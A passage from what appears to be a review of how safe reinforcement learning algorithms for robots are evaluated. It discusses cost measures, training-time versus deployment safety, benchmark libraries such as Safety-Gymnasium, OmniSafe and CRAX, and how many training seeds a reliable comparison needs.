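The argument for expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) is that long violations do more harm than short ones, and that short ones teach the agent where the boundary lies. This is reasonable for a motor that overheats or a worker exposed to noise, but less convincing for collisions, where a single time step of contact may injure someone and 20 separate contacts may be worse than one long one.

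EMCC also depends on batch size. Suppose policy B spends its 200 unsafe steps in one stretch of a 1,000-step episode. A batch of one episode then gives an average score of 0.02. A batch of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one bad episode, so the average score rises to 0.13, although the policy has not changed. In the paper's experiments on its own simple navigation tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected ten episodes per training cycle, and the three other algorithms collected one. If the formula uses these batches, the comparison puts TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO at a disadvantage.

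### Safety during training and after it

All the measures above can apply either to the finished policy or to everything the agent did while learning. Some algorithms are better at one than at the other. Suppose two algorithms each train for 2,000 episodes:

| | Algorithm X | Algorithm Y |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps per episode, first 1,000 episodes | 200 | 24 |
| Unsafe steps per episode, last 1,000 episodes | 5 | 24 |
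| Unsafe steps in training | 205,000 | 48,000 |
| Unsafe steps per episode after training | 5 | 24 |

If training takes place in a simulator, X is better because its 205,000 unsafe steps harm nobody. *SB-TRPO* and Zhang and colleagues both focus on this case. *SB-TRPO* assumes that training happens in simulation or in a controlled environment that keeps violations contained, and it does not address safe exploration.

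If the robot learns in the real world, unsafe steps during training and service both count. After N episodes of service, X has caused 205,000 + 5N unsafe steps and Y has caused 48,000 + 24N. Y has caused fewer until N reaches about 8,300. A single robot might take a year to run that many episodes, but a thousand robots that share the trained policy would need only nine episodes each.

Totaling harm over training is only appropriate if less harm later can make up for more harm early on. A hospital would probably not accept a robot that injured patients during its first 1,000 episodes just because it became gentler later. A robot that learns around people should be acceptably safe from its first real step, and neither the final policy nor a total over training shows whether it is. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* comes closer by scoring each third of training separately,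 though a very unsafe first day could still go unnoticed in the score for a third of a long run.

Many robots will learn first in a simulator and then on the real machine. For these robots, unsafe steps should count from the moment the real machine starts moving. Ji and colleagues, like Ray and colleagues before them, expect more training to move into the real world. If they are right, measures of the final policy will leave out more of the harm than they do now.

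### One standard measure or several

The best argument for a single measure is that it stops researchers from choosing the one that suits them. Papers often introduce a new measure together with an algorithm designed to do well on it. *SB-TRPO* introduced safety probability and safe reward alongside an algorithm for zero-cost constraints. Moghimi and Ávila Pires, whose algorithm penalises excess cost, highlighted how often episodes went over the limit. Both papers also report ordinary return and cost, so readers can judge the new algorithms by the older measures too. Hao and colleagues' main benchmark table gives only the violation rate and the return, which makes its results hard to compare with those from Safety Gym or CRAX.

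A standard measure also keeps old results useful. If every paper reports mean cost with a limit of 25, a reader can at least compare papers that use the same version of a task.

The argument for using several measures is that harms differ in how they occur over time. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* gives the example of a heating system that saves energy while keeping a building comfortable. A comfortable afternoon can offset an hour that is slightly too cold, so an average over the day makes sense. A collision cannot be offset, so the probability that an episode includes one is more informative. For a motor that burns out after ten seconds of continuous overload, the relevant measure is the duration of the longest overload. No single measure would rank policies correctly for all three.

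The second argument seems stronger for deciding whether a robot is safe, and the first for comparing algorithms. Researchers could serve both purposes with little extra work by keeping mean cost as the common main measure and also publishing the cost of every test episode. For CRAX, with ten seeds and 128 test episodes, that means 1,280 numbers per algorithm and task. Readers could then calculate the share of episodes over any limit, the mean of the worst tenth, the average excess, or the share with no violation. Measuring unbroken runs would require a record of every step, which is larger but still manageable for test episodes.

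Even if papers published the costs, some comparisons would still be unfair, because an algorithm trained to limit the mean cost is not trained to avoid rare bad episodes. Judging CPO by its violation rate, as Hao and colleagues do, tests it on a target it was not designed to meet. The result is useful for choosing an algorithm for a hard constraint, but it is weak evidence that CPO performs badly on the problem it was designed to solve.

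The conflict between the measures may also be smaller in practice than in the invented example. In the experiments of Moghimi and Ávila Pires, replacing the limit on the mean in UCP-Mean with a penalty on excess cost cut the share of episodes over the limit from 36.4% to 9.4% and reduced the return by only 2%. The return was 9% lower than that of UCP-NR-Mean, the variant with the highest return. These results cover one task and one family of algorithms, but they suggest that a stricter definition of safety need not reduce the return much.

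## Safety-Gymnasium, SafePO and OmniSafe: shared environments and shared code

Nobody can rerun a paper's experiments if the software no longer installs, even if the paper publishes every setting and every cost. Safety Gym ran into this problem early. It controls the MuJoCo simulator through the Python package mujoco-py, which Ji and colleagues report received no updates or support after 2021.

### How a published result stops running

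To rerun a Safety Gym experiment, a researcher needs the algorithm's code and compatible versions of the software it depends on. The code calls Safety Gym, which calls mujoco-py, which needs particular versions of a compiler. Safety Gym also relies on version 1.17.4 of numpy, a Python package for working with arrays of numbers, and Ji and colleagues describe two resulting errors that stop an unchanged algorithm and task from running. In one, the compiled code stops because an array object occupies 80 bytes of memory instead of the required 96. In the other, the program tries to use a numpy feature that the installed version lacks.

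The researcher can try to reassemble the old software or update the code to run on current software. Updating the code changes the experiment, which makes it closer to a replication than a reproduction and makes a different result harder to interpret.

*Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec et al., 2024) describes a similar case in ordinary reinforcement learning. The reference code for the IMPALA algorithm was public but no longer maintained, and its raw results were not available. Other groups had replicated the algorithm but shared only smoothed curves for selected Atari games. The developers of a newer version therefore had to rerun the old algorithm to compare the two.

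Huang and colleagues store each run with its settings, seed, exact command and the versions of all the software it used. Their collection holds about 25,000 runs, which took 72,000 hours. Researchers can often use the stored results without rerunning anything. The collection covers ordinary reinforcement learning, so safety researchers would need an equivalent that also records safety cost.

### What changed in Safety-Gymnasium

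Safety-Gymnasium calls MuJoCo directly, and users can install it with one command. Ji and colleagues kept Safety Gym's three robots and added Racecar, which steers with its front wheels like a real car, and the four-legged Ant. They also added Circle, Run and velocity tasks to the existing Goal, Button and Push tasks. In the velocity tasks, each step above the speed limit incurs a cost of 1. In another group of tasks, two robotic hands throw and catch a ball. One forefinger joint can bend 20 degrees to either side, but bending it more than 10 degrees counts as unsafe.

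Other tasks give the robot only camera images, with or without depth, of places such as a construction site or a racetrack. Without Safety Gym's separate sensor channels, the robot has to work out which objects are dangerous, which makes these tasks harder in a way that matters for real robots.

The adjustment that steadied the Car model, which Ji and colleagues also made to Point, affects tasks whose names are familiar from Safety Gym. A steadier car can probably hold a narrower line between hazards, so any algorithm might earn more reward with it at the same cost. Comparing a new algorithm's score on Safety-Gymnasium's Car tasks with PPO-Lagrangian's 2019 score in Safety Gym would therefore be unreliable.

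Ji and colleagues criticise two other features of Safety Gym. One of its simulated distance sensors, the "natural lidar", could not detect low-lying objects. Safety Gym also gives a single cost of 0 or 1 per step. They object that knocking a vase hard should cost more than nudging it, and that an algorithm cannot learn about several constraints from one merged signal. These objections are reasonable, but adding up separate costs changes what a limit means. A car that hits a vase while inside a hazard could incur two units in one step instead of one, and a limit of 25 would allow only 12 such steps.

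### Checking SafePO

SafePO, the companion library, contains 16 algorithms, each in its own file, so a reader can study one without searching the whole library. During training, SafePO can record more than 40 quantities, including CPO's weight on cost, ν, which is useful for finding out why one version of CPO exceeds the cost limit and another does not.

Ji and colleagues checked SafePO against the original papers, well-known code and the results of older libraries, but each check has limits. Papers omit details, such as whether to rescale advantages, and a line-by-line comparison with existing code can carry over that code's mistakes. When results differ from those of an older library, as they did for CPO, the comparison does not show which program is right.

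PPO ignores cost, so if it trains well it should earn at least as much reward as an algorithm that has to limit cost. But in the published scores for the first level of Circle with the Point robot, PPO earned 54.6, while CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and the PID-Lagrangian version earned between 90 and 94. PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and CUP, which corrects each update to keep it within the cost limit, earned between 45 and 47. With the Car robot, CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and the PID-Lagrangian version earned 36 to 37, and the other four algorithms earned 17 to 22.

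The gap of roughly a factor of two with both robots could come from a difference in set-up, such as episode length, or PPO may have trained badly. Ant, Doggo and Racecar show no such gap, so the cause seems to be specific to these two robots.

Poor PPO training also distorts scores measured relative to PPO. On the first level of Push with Point, RCPO, another Lagrangian algorithm, achieved 5.3 times PPO's return while staying within the cost limit. PPO's return was only 0.8, so the high ratio mostly shows that PPO had hardly learned the task.

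### OmniSafe's shared parts and published baselines

OmniSafe, a larger library from an overlapping group of developers, builds its algorithms from shared parts. Adapters connect the algorithms to the environments, so a user can add a task without rewriting each algorithm, and several copies of an environment can run in parallel. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives the commands for rerunning its baselines, plotting the results and making videos of the trained policies. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO and CPO, learn only from the current policy's experience, while off-policy algorithms also reuse older experience.

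OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* uses the same settings in every environment, whereas Stable-Baselines3, a general reinforcement learning library, has different settings for each. Using the same settings makes the baselines easier to rerun, but probably understates what the algorithms could achieve after tuning. OmniSafe also publishes a standard deviation with each score. For example, the off-policy algorithm DDPG scored 861 on Ant's velocity task, with a standard deviation of 198, so a rerun that scores 700 doesn't necessarily indicate a fault.

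OmniSafe's presentation of costs during training is less helpful. Its *Case Study* charts episode costs from five seeds to compare how far algorithms exceed the limit at their worst, but it leaves out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which can include accidents. Suppose a policy costs 20 in 99 episodes out of 100 and 500 in the other. Its mean cost is 24.8 and its standard deviation is about 48, so the filter removes anything above about 168. The chart would then show a policy that always costs 20.

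### GUARD's robots and its common backbone

*GUARD* draws on Safety Gym but criticises earlier benchmarks, including Safety-Gymnasium, for offering too few robots, constraints and goals for locomotion tasks. Its robots include a drone and an arm, which move in three dimensions, and its tasks include chasing and defending as well as reaching a target. Objects can bounce off each other on contact. The paper gives the number of robots as 11 in its list of contributions but eight in its description of the test suite.

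*GUARD* also differs in building all eight of its algorithms on TRPO, with the same network size and training procedure. Seven of them add a safety component. One adds a penalty that grows steeply as the cost approaches the limit. Another, the safety layer, leaves the policy unchanged and replaces each action it proposes with the nearest one that a learned model predicts to be safe.

The common base makes it easier to attribute a difference in results to the safety component. But a component may work better with the algorithm it was designed for. *GUARD* can show which safety component works best with TRPO. An engineer who wants to use a published algorithm unchanged would learn more from a faithful copy, which SafePO aims to provide.

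### Fixed datasets for offline learning

Two algorithms that train on the same task in any of these libraries still gather different experience, because they choose different actions. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) removes this difference by using offline learning. Offline algorithms learn from recorded episodes and never act during training, so they can all start from the same data.

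Liu and colleagues produced the recordings by training policies with several safe algorithms and a range of cost limits. They then removed near-duplicates so that the data would cover many combinations of reward and cost. The dataset contains more than 75,000 episodes from 38 tasks: 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym and nine from MetaDrive, a driving simulator. They also published the code for training these policies and for the offline algorithms they compare.

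Researchers can make the data harder with filters that thin it out, discard episodes within a chosen range of reward and cost, or relabel dangerous episodes as safe and rewarding. The filters involve no randomness, so two laboratories that use the same settings get identical data. Scoring does not depend on a fresh PPO run either:

normalised reward = 100 × (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

Here R is the policy's return, and r_min and r_max are fixed for each task. If they are 10 and 50, a return of 30 always scores 50, even when a filter has removed the best episodes from the training data. Liu and colleagues add a small number, ε, to both the cost and the limit before dividing the cost by the limit, so that the formula also works when the limit is zero. At that limit the score depends heavily on ε. A cost of 5 scores 6 with ε = 1 and 51 with ε = 0.1, so researchers need to report the value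 they used.

Two groups can still choose different settings, seeds and network sizes, or write different programs for the same algorithm. They also have to test the finished policy in a simulator. If the simulated robot has changed since Liu and colleagues recorded the data, the policy will control a different robot from the one it was trained on. The origin of the data may also matter. Some of the reference policies came from PID-Lagrangian methods, and two of the offline algorithms also use a PID multiplier, though it is unclear whether this helps them.

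Offline results also cannot settle disputes about algorithms such as CPO, which must collect their own data. Offline learning trains on recordings that already contain accidents, so it causes no new ones and does not test whether an algorithm can explore safely.

### Whether the numbers now agree

Recent papers use the shared tasks. Spoor and colleagues used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks in 2025, and *SB-TRPO* used seven. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, tested a new training constraint on several more. They added it to two existing off-policy algorithms, SAC-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian, so each baseline differs from the new method mainly in that constraint. OmniSafe's introduction, copied on the open-source software tracker Ecosyste.ms, includes a section on publications that use the library. These examples don't show what share of the field uses the libraries.

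Research groups using the same tasks have reported different scores. The table compares the results two groups reported for two Lagrangian methods, trained with the Point robot and a cost limit of 25. Ji and colleagues' scores are for the first level of each task, and Spoor and colleagues' scores appear to be too. Each cell gives the return, then the cost.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, Ji | PPO-Lagrangian, Spoor | PID version, Ji | PID version, Spoor |
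|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 47.0, 23.3 | 41.8, 19.9 | 93.8, 52.2 | 46.1, 23.4 |
| Goal | 12.5, 37.6 | 22.8, 25.5 | 8.2, 26.3 | 24.7, 30.8 |
| Button | 5.8, 33.0 | 5.6, 26.7 | −0.1, 20.9 | 5.4, 24.9 |
| Push | 0.8, 33.2 | 4.4, 25.4 | 0.3, 8.9 | 5.5, 20.4 |

The two returns reported for PPO-Lagrangian are close on Button and fairly close on Circle, but one is almost twice the other on Goal and more than five times the other on Push. For the PID version, the returns differ on all four tasks. On Circle, Ji and colleagues report about twice the return and twice the cost for the PID version, which again could be due to a difference in set-up.

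Differences in settings may explain much of the rest. Ji and colleagues used a proportional gain of 0.1 for the PID version, a thousand times the value Spoor and colleagues chose. Ji and colleagues also scored performance in separate tests after training, while Spoor and colleagues averaged it over the last 5% of training.

The verdict on a new algorithm can therefore depend on which paper a researcher copies the baseline score from. An algorithm that earns 15 on Goal within the cost limit would look like an advance on the 12.5 that Ji and colleagues report. It would look much less impressive next to 22.8, even though that score came with a cost half a unit over the limit. The libraries are more useful for rerunning the baseline alongside the new algorithm, with the same training and tuning budget.

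Broad patterns are more consistent across the libraries than scores are. Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian's costs fluctuate more than CPO's, and that PID control reduces the worst deviations. OmniSafe reports the same. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than confirmation from an unrelated group, because the same people worked on both libraries.

SafePO and OmniSafe have also spread Ray and colleagues' unexplained cost limit of 25 by using it for their baselines. *SB-TRPO* argues that a positive limit confuses the definition of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. For harms that a designer can tolerate in small amounts, a common limit at least makes results easier to compare, although there is no particular reason for it to be 25.

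### When many papers share one bug

Papers that rely on the same library also share its mistakes. OmniSafe's changelog, which Safety CLI reproduces, lists a correction to the performance of its second-order algorithms, the family that includes CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. It also lists a fix to PPO's entropy loss, the term that encourages a policy to vary its actions, and a correction to the performance of Simmer, another safe algorithm, together with new settings.

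Each of these corrections affected only some of the algorithms, so it could have changed which one came first. Results from before a correction stay out of date unless the experiments are rerun, so readers need to know which version of the library a paper used to check whether it is affected.

The argument for sharing code despite this is that more people examine it. In Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / PKU-Alignment/omnisafe issues and pull requests*, users question P3O's performance and the way SAC-Lagrangian updates its cost estimate. Such questions don't prove there is a bug, but they might never come up if only one laboratory used the code. Fixing a mistake in a shared library also fixes it for all later experiments that use the new version, whereas the same mistake in twenty private programs must be fixed twenty times. Programs by unrelated groups remain a valuable check because they are less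 likely to contain the same error.

### Fitting algorithms to familiar tasks

Researchers may also end up designing algorithms for the benchmark. Even with reshuffled layouts, they can keep adjusting an algorithm until it performs well with round hazards and speed limits.

Selecting tasks can produce the same effect without any adjustment. Ji and colleagues report results on 46 single-agent tasks, while a typical later paper reports on seven or eight. If a new algorithm is exactly as good as its baseline and chance decides which one wins each task, it will win about 23 of the 46. A researcher who reports only eight of those wins can make the algorithm appear better on every task shown. Even if every researcher reports honestly, journals may prefer the algorithms that happen to do well on the popular tasks.

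The choice of tasks also affects how much a comparison can reveal. Ji and colleagues report that the safe algorithms earn almost the same reward on the velocity tasks. The navigation tasks separate them more clearly, but their random layouts make the results noisier. Researchers who want to show a difference therefore have a reason to favour the noisier navigation tasks.

Choosing the tasks before running any experiments would prevent selective reporting. Testing the finished algorithm on a second benchmark, without further tuning, would show whether it had become too specialised to the first. *GUARD* would suit this because its robots and constraints differ. For offline algorithms, a new filter setting can create another test with little effort.

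### Changing versions and departing maintainers

A benchmark's tasks can change while its name stays the same. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*, version 1.1.0 updated the construction-site and Formula One camera tasks, and version 1.2.0 changed how agents interact in the multi-agent environments. If a paper reports a result on one of these tasks without the package version, readers cannot tell which version of the task it used.

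It is better to give a changed task a new version number and keep the old version available, so that old results stay attached to the old name. According to its *Release Notes*, the Farama Foundation did this for a related collection of robotics tasks in October 2024, when it added Fetch-v3 and HandReach-v2 to fix reproducibility problems. Some of Safety-Gymnasium's tasks also have version numbers, such as SafetyAntVelocity-v1, but these only help if they change whenever the task does.

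Safety-Gymnasium now appears dated. In November 2024, its newest package was version 1.2.1, released in August 2023. By June 2026, its repository had ten open issues and had not changed for more than a year. It builds on Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's standard interface between agents and environments, and its changelog records an update to Gymnasium version 0.28.1. The *Gymnasium Release Notes* show that Gymnasium had reached version 1.2.3 by December 2025 and 1.3.0 after that. OmniSafe's developers test it on Python 3.8 to 3.10.

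A benchmark repository that has not been updated for a long time may still be maintained, and the pause has an advantage because the tasks stay the same. But the benchmark can stop working with newer versions of the software around it, as happened to Safety Gym. Recording the exact version of every package, as Huang and colleagues do, makes it easier to rebuild an old experiment, but a new algorithm that needs current software may not run in the same installation as the old benchmark. Somebody then has to update the benchmark, rerun the old baselines on it and publish how much their scores have changed.

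## CRAX and the number of training runs a comparison needs

A researcher who reruns a baseline next to a new algorithm still has to decide how many times to run each. Some of the papers above use three or five runs per task, which may be too few because runs that differ only in their seed can produce very different results. CRAX makes training fast enough to measure how many runs a comparison needs.

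### Why runs with the same settings end far apart

The policy gathers its own training data, so small early differences in the network's starting weights, the layouts or the actions the agent tries can grow. A car that reaches a goal by luck in its first episodes learns from that success, while an unlucky car has little to learn from. Two runs with the same seed can also differ, because exact repeatability is often impractical on graphics processors (*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, 2026).

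Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, trained one algorithm 40 times on each of five simulated control tasks. On a walking task, several runs had made no progress halfway through training, and most of those never recovered. The other runs ended with fairly similar scores. Unlucky starting weights did not explain the failures, because pairs of runs with the same starting weights and first experiences had almost uncorrelated scores. In the failed runs, the network kept sending commands close to their maximum or minimum values. At those extremes, adjusting the weights barely changes the command, so the algorithm got almost no signal about how to improve.

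Robots that handle objects show a similar spread. On a tool-hanging task in *SPIRE* (2024), one run finished with a success rate of 88% and another with 0%. The paper links such failures to sudden changes during training and describes five runs as too few to estimate how often they happen. Training scores may not reveal these differences. In one experiment in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), runs that had looked similar during training ranged from about 26% to 67% success in the final test across seeds.

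With few runs, a statistical test can even find a difference between two sets of results from the same algorithm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times with identical settings on a simulated running robot and split the runs into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, so this one split shows that the problem can occur but not how often. *GEP-PG* (2018) measured how often it occurs with larger groups by repeatedly dividing 40 runs of another algorithm into two groups of 20. On a simple car task, the tests found a difference in 0% to 5.1% of the comparisons, which is no more than the expected rate of false positives.

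### What a 95% confidence interval means

Researchers often show this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval around the average score. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, explain it through repetition. If many groups repeated the experiment with new runs and each calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average, which is the average over an unlimited number of runs. For n runs with a standard deviation of s, a common formula is

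average ± t × s / √n

where t is about 4.3 for three runs, 2.8 for five, 2.3 for ten and 2.1 for 20.

The interval estimates the average across runs, so a single run can fall far outside it. Suppose nine training runs produce policies with a cost of 15 and the tenth produces one with a cost of 110. The average is 24.5, just within the limit of 25, and the interval runs from about 3 to 46, far below the unsafe policy's 110. The interval also covers only the randomness between runs of this program, with these settings, on this task. A different program or clip setting could move the average well outside it.

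### Simulation and learning on the same processor

Safety-Gymnasium simulates most of its robots on the main processor, which limits how quickly an algorithm can gather experience. CRAX runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor, which is good at doing many similar calculations at once. It uses MJX, a version of the MuJoCo simulator for such hardware, and by default trains with 2,048 copies of a task in parallel.

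The benchmark has eight tasks. Goal, Circle, Push and Velocity are based on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and the other four are new. In Height, a humanoid must move forward under a low ceiling. In Lift, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping certain feet off the ground. In Pathway, a two-legged robot must step around hazards. In Reach, an arm must reach a target without crossing hazards. Each task has three levels. In Lift, for example, the robot must keep two feet up at level 1, three at level 2 and four at level 3.

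Tomilin and colleagues tested plain PPO and seven safe algorithms, five of which appeared earlier: PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO. The other two are PPOCost, which subtracts cost from reward at a fixed rate, and PPOSauté, which lets the policy observe how much of its cost budget remains.

In a speed comparison on three tasks, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at between 3,000 and 20,000 simulated steps per second. It was faster than CRAX with only a few copies of a task running at once, but ran out of memory beyond 256 copies. CRAX reached about 340,000 steps per second with the humanoid and about 1 million on the other two tasks, which is 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak.

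Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the full evaluation takes two weeks on one H100 graphics processor and would take close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. Eight algorithms, eight tasks, three levels and ten seeds make 1,920 runs of 500 million steps each, or 960 billion steps in total. At 20,000 steps per second, simulation alone would take about a year and a half, so the estimate for Safety-Gymnasium does not seem exaggerated.

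But it assumes that the Safety-Gymnasium runs are just as long. *SB-TRPO* used 20 million steps per run, and at that length Safety-Gymnasium could simulate all 1,920 runs in about 22 days. Much of CRAX's extra speed therefore goes to longer training for harder tasks, which leaves less for additional seeds.

### Twenty seeds on eight tasks

Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on level 1 of all eight tasks to find out how many seeds they needed. Across tasks, the half-width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. It narrowed slowly after that. With three seeds, the intervals around the training curves overlapped for most of training, so the order of the algorithms was unclear.

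Some of the early narrowing would occur with any data. By the formula above, going from three runs to five halves the interval even if the spread between runs stays the same.

With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Goal and Circle but about 30% on Push, Lift and Pathway. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, although doubling the number of seeds would have reduced it to about 20% if the spread had stayed the same. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent occasionally fails to learn a useful policy, so the later runs probably included more of these failures.

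On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A researcher who stopped at three could not have told from the interval that it was too narrow.

These percentages are averaged over reward, cost and all eight algorithms, so they are only a rough guide to any one comparison. They can also become very large when the average reward or cost is close to zero. The half-width on Lift was 382% with two seeds, but FOCOPS earned a reward of only 0.4 there, so a small absolute difference between its runs would be a large percentage.

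The number of seeds a researcher needs depends on the size of the difference to be detected. If both algorithms use the same seeds, a standard approximation is

n ≈ 7.85 × s² / Δ²

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the algorithms from seed to seed, and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If s is 10, a difference of 10 needs about eight seeds and a difference of 5 about 32. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to language models trained by reinforcement learning. It arrives at 16 seeds per algorithm for a gain of five percentage points and about 100 for a gain of two.

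### No algorithm won everywhere

The eight tasks at three levels give 24 comparisons. An algorithm wins a comparison if it has the highest reward among the algorithms with an average cost below 25.

| Algorithm | Wins out of 24 | Comparisons in which it was safe |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 1 | 79% |
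| PPOCost | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 25% |

PPO-Lagrangian was the safest but often earned little reward. On level 3 of Push, it earned 5.8 while FOCOPS earned 40.8, and both stayed within the cost limit. FOCOPS did well at navigation but hardly learned to walk. PPO won on two tasks only because its costs there happened to be below 25.

Several of these verdicts depend on very small differences in cost. On level 1 of Goal, FOCOPS had the highest reward, 37.2, but its cost was 25.1, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. The PID version failed five comparisons, always with a cost between 25.2 and 26.5, so with a limit of 27 it would have been safe in all 24. PPOSauté's cost of 94 on level 1 of Goal also counts as one failure, the same as each of these smaller violations.

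Turning a measurement into a yes-or-no verdict also discards information. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) compared two algorithms on a small grid. About ten seeds, shared by both algorithms, were enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points in their success rates. Detecting the same difference from verdicts on whether each run had learned the task would have taken about 100 seeds, because 76% of the variation in those verdicts came from chance during testing. These figures don't apply directly to CRAX, whose safe and unsafe labels are based on averages over ten runs, but costs of 24.9 and 25.1 are too close for a label to mean much. When the noise comes from testing, researchers can reduce it by running more test episodes, which take far less compute than training runs.

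The table also describes only finished policies. P3O has the most wins, but of the four algorithms whose training Tomilin and colleagues examined in detail, it exceeded the limit the most on every level 1 task except Circle.

### Unsafe policies that a few seeds miss

If an algorithm produces an unsafe policy in one training run out of ten, the chance that n runs include no unsafe policy is 0.9ⁿ.

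| Training runs | Chance of missing the problem | Failure rate still plausible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | Up to 56% |
| 10 | 0.35 | Up to 28% |
| 20 | 0.12 | Up to 16% |
| 50 | 0.005 | Up to 7% |

If one training run in ten produces an unsafe policy, a researcher who uses three seeds would miss the problem nearly three times out of four, and one who uses ten seeds would miss it about a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe policy, a researcher needs 29 runs, or 299 if only one run in 100 goes wrong.

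The last column gives the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the same method and reports an interval of 0% to 7.1% for an event that occurred in none of its 50 runs.

These calculations concern the algorithm, whereas the test episodes discussed earlier concern one finished policy. An engineer who trains in a simulator can discard bad policies and install one that has passed enough tests. If one training run in ten fails, that engineer mainly loses computing time. If the robot learns in the real world, each failed run can do damage, so the failure rate is itself a measure of safety.

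### Better statistics for a handful of runs

Agarwal and colleagues accept that most researchers can do only three to ten runs per task. To make better use of those runs, one of their recommendations is to calculate a single confidence interval for all tasks together, using a stratified bootstrap. For each task, the program randomly draws as many runs as there were originally, and the same run can be drawn more than once. It then calculates the overall score and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval. On a set of Atari games, this worked well with ten runs per game, but with three the intervals were too narrow.

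They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This is sensible for comparing typical reward but risky for judging safety. In the earlier example, with nine policies at a cost of 15 and one at 110, the interquartile mean is 15 because the dangerous policy is dropped. Their performance profiles suit safety better because they show the share of runs above each score. A profile of the costs in this example would show that 10% of the runs exceed 25.

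Safety researchers have adopted some of these methods. *Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) claims to be the first safety benchmark to include statistical uncertainty in its test scores. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports interquartile means and bootstrap intervals from ten seeds, both for reward and for the number of times a robot falls. It acknowledges that the intervals overlap for two of the leads in its main table. On one task, its algorithm reached the target score in three of ten runs and a rival version did so in five, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.65).

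### Whether rigorous benchmarking is affordable

Better statistics may not be enough. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that ranking algorithms reliably often takes more training runs than researchers can carry out. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic tasks and treated the results as the truth. They then drew smaller samples to see what researchers with fewer runs would have concluded. With 100 seeds and equal weight on every task, the average interval was still about 0.15 wide, on a scale that runs mostly from 0 to 1. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds unless one was clearly ahead on every task.

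Jordan and colleagues also advise against trusting bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 seeds, while Agarwal and colleagues found ten sufficient. Jordan and colleagues used a stricter test. They required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time, and they averaged every run, including the worst. Agarwal and colleagues checked one algorithm at a time, using medians and interquartile means, which extreme runs affect less. The stricter test seems more relevant to safety, where the worst runs matter.

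The second objection is that a benchmark shows which algorithm did best but not why. In a survey of papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, Jordan and colleagues found benchmark comparisons in 91% of the 144 papers with experiments. Only 35% included what they call scientific testing, a controlled experiment on how an algorithm works. As an example, they tested exploration methods in a small maze and measured how close each policy came to the best possible behaviour from every position. Starting episodes in rarely visited positions improved the policy across more of the maze, which a table of final scores would not have shown. When even a second full run isn't feasible, a researcher can pause training, change one component, continue briefly, and then return to the point where training paused and try another change.

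Some experiments in safe reinforcement learning isolate the effect of one part of an algorithm. Achiam and colleagues, for example, ran CPO with and without cost shaping, which showed what the safety margin contributed. Such experiments help explain how an algorithm works, but engineers still need many runs to estimate how often it will produce an unsafe policy.

### How much faster simulation helps

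CRAX weakens the objection that many training runs take too much computing time, but does not remove it. If ten seeds take two weeks on one graphics processor, 100 seeds would take 20 weeks, or two weeks on ten processors, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. The same 100 runs on Safety-Gymnasium would take nearly ten years on one machine. Even with CRAX, 1,000 seeds would take almost four years on one graphics processor.

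Researchers can also use the speed for controlled experiments. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and found that tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it. Their sweep of PPO's clip, described earlier, is another example.

Faster simulation does not guarantee more careful comparisons, though. Agarwal and colleagues doubted that more computing power would solve the problem for future benchmarks, since even old video games and simple simulated robots had caused it. CRAX partly supports their view, because its designers used some of the extra speed to make the tasks harder.

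Making training more consistent might help as much as making it faster. Bjorck and colleagues combined several small changes to their algorithm, such as rescaling the output of one network layer, and cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks to less than a third. The number of seeds needed to detect a given difference grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a threefold cut reduces it to about a ninth. Their tasks had no cost limit, so their results don't show whether similar changes would also make costs more consistent.

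### Checking CRAX against Safety-Gymnasium

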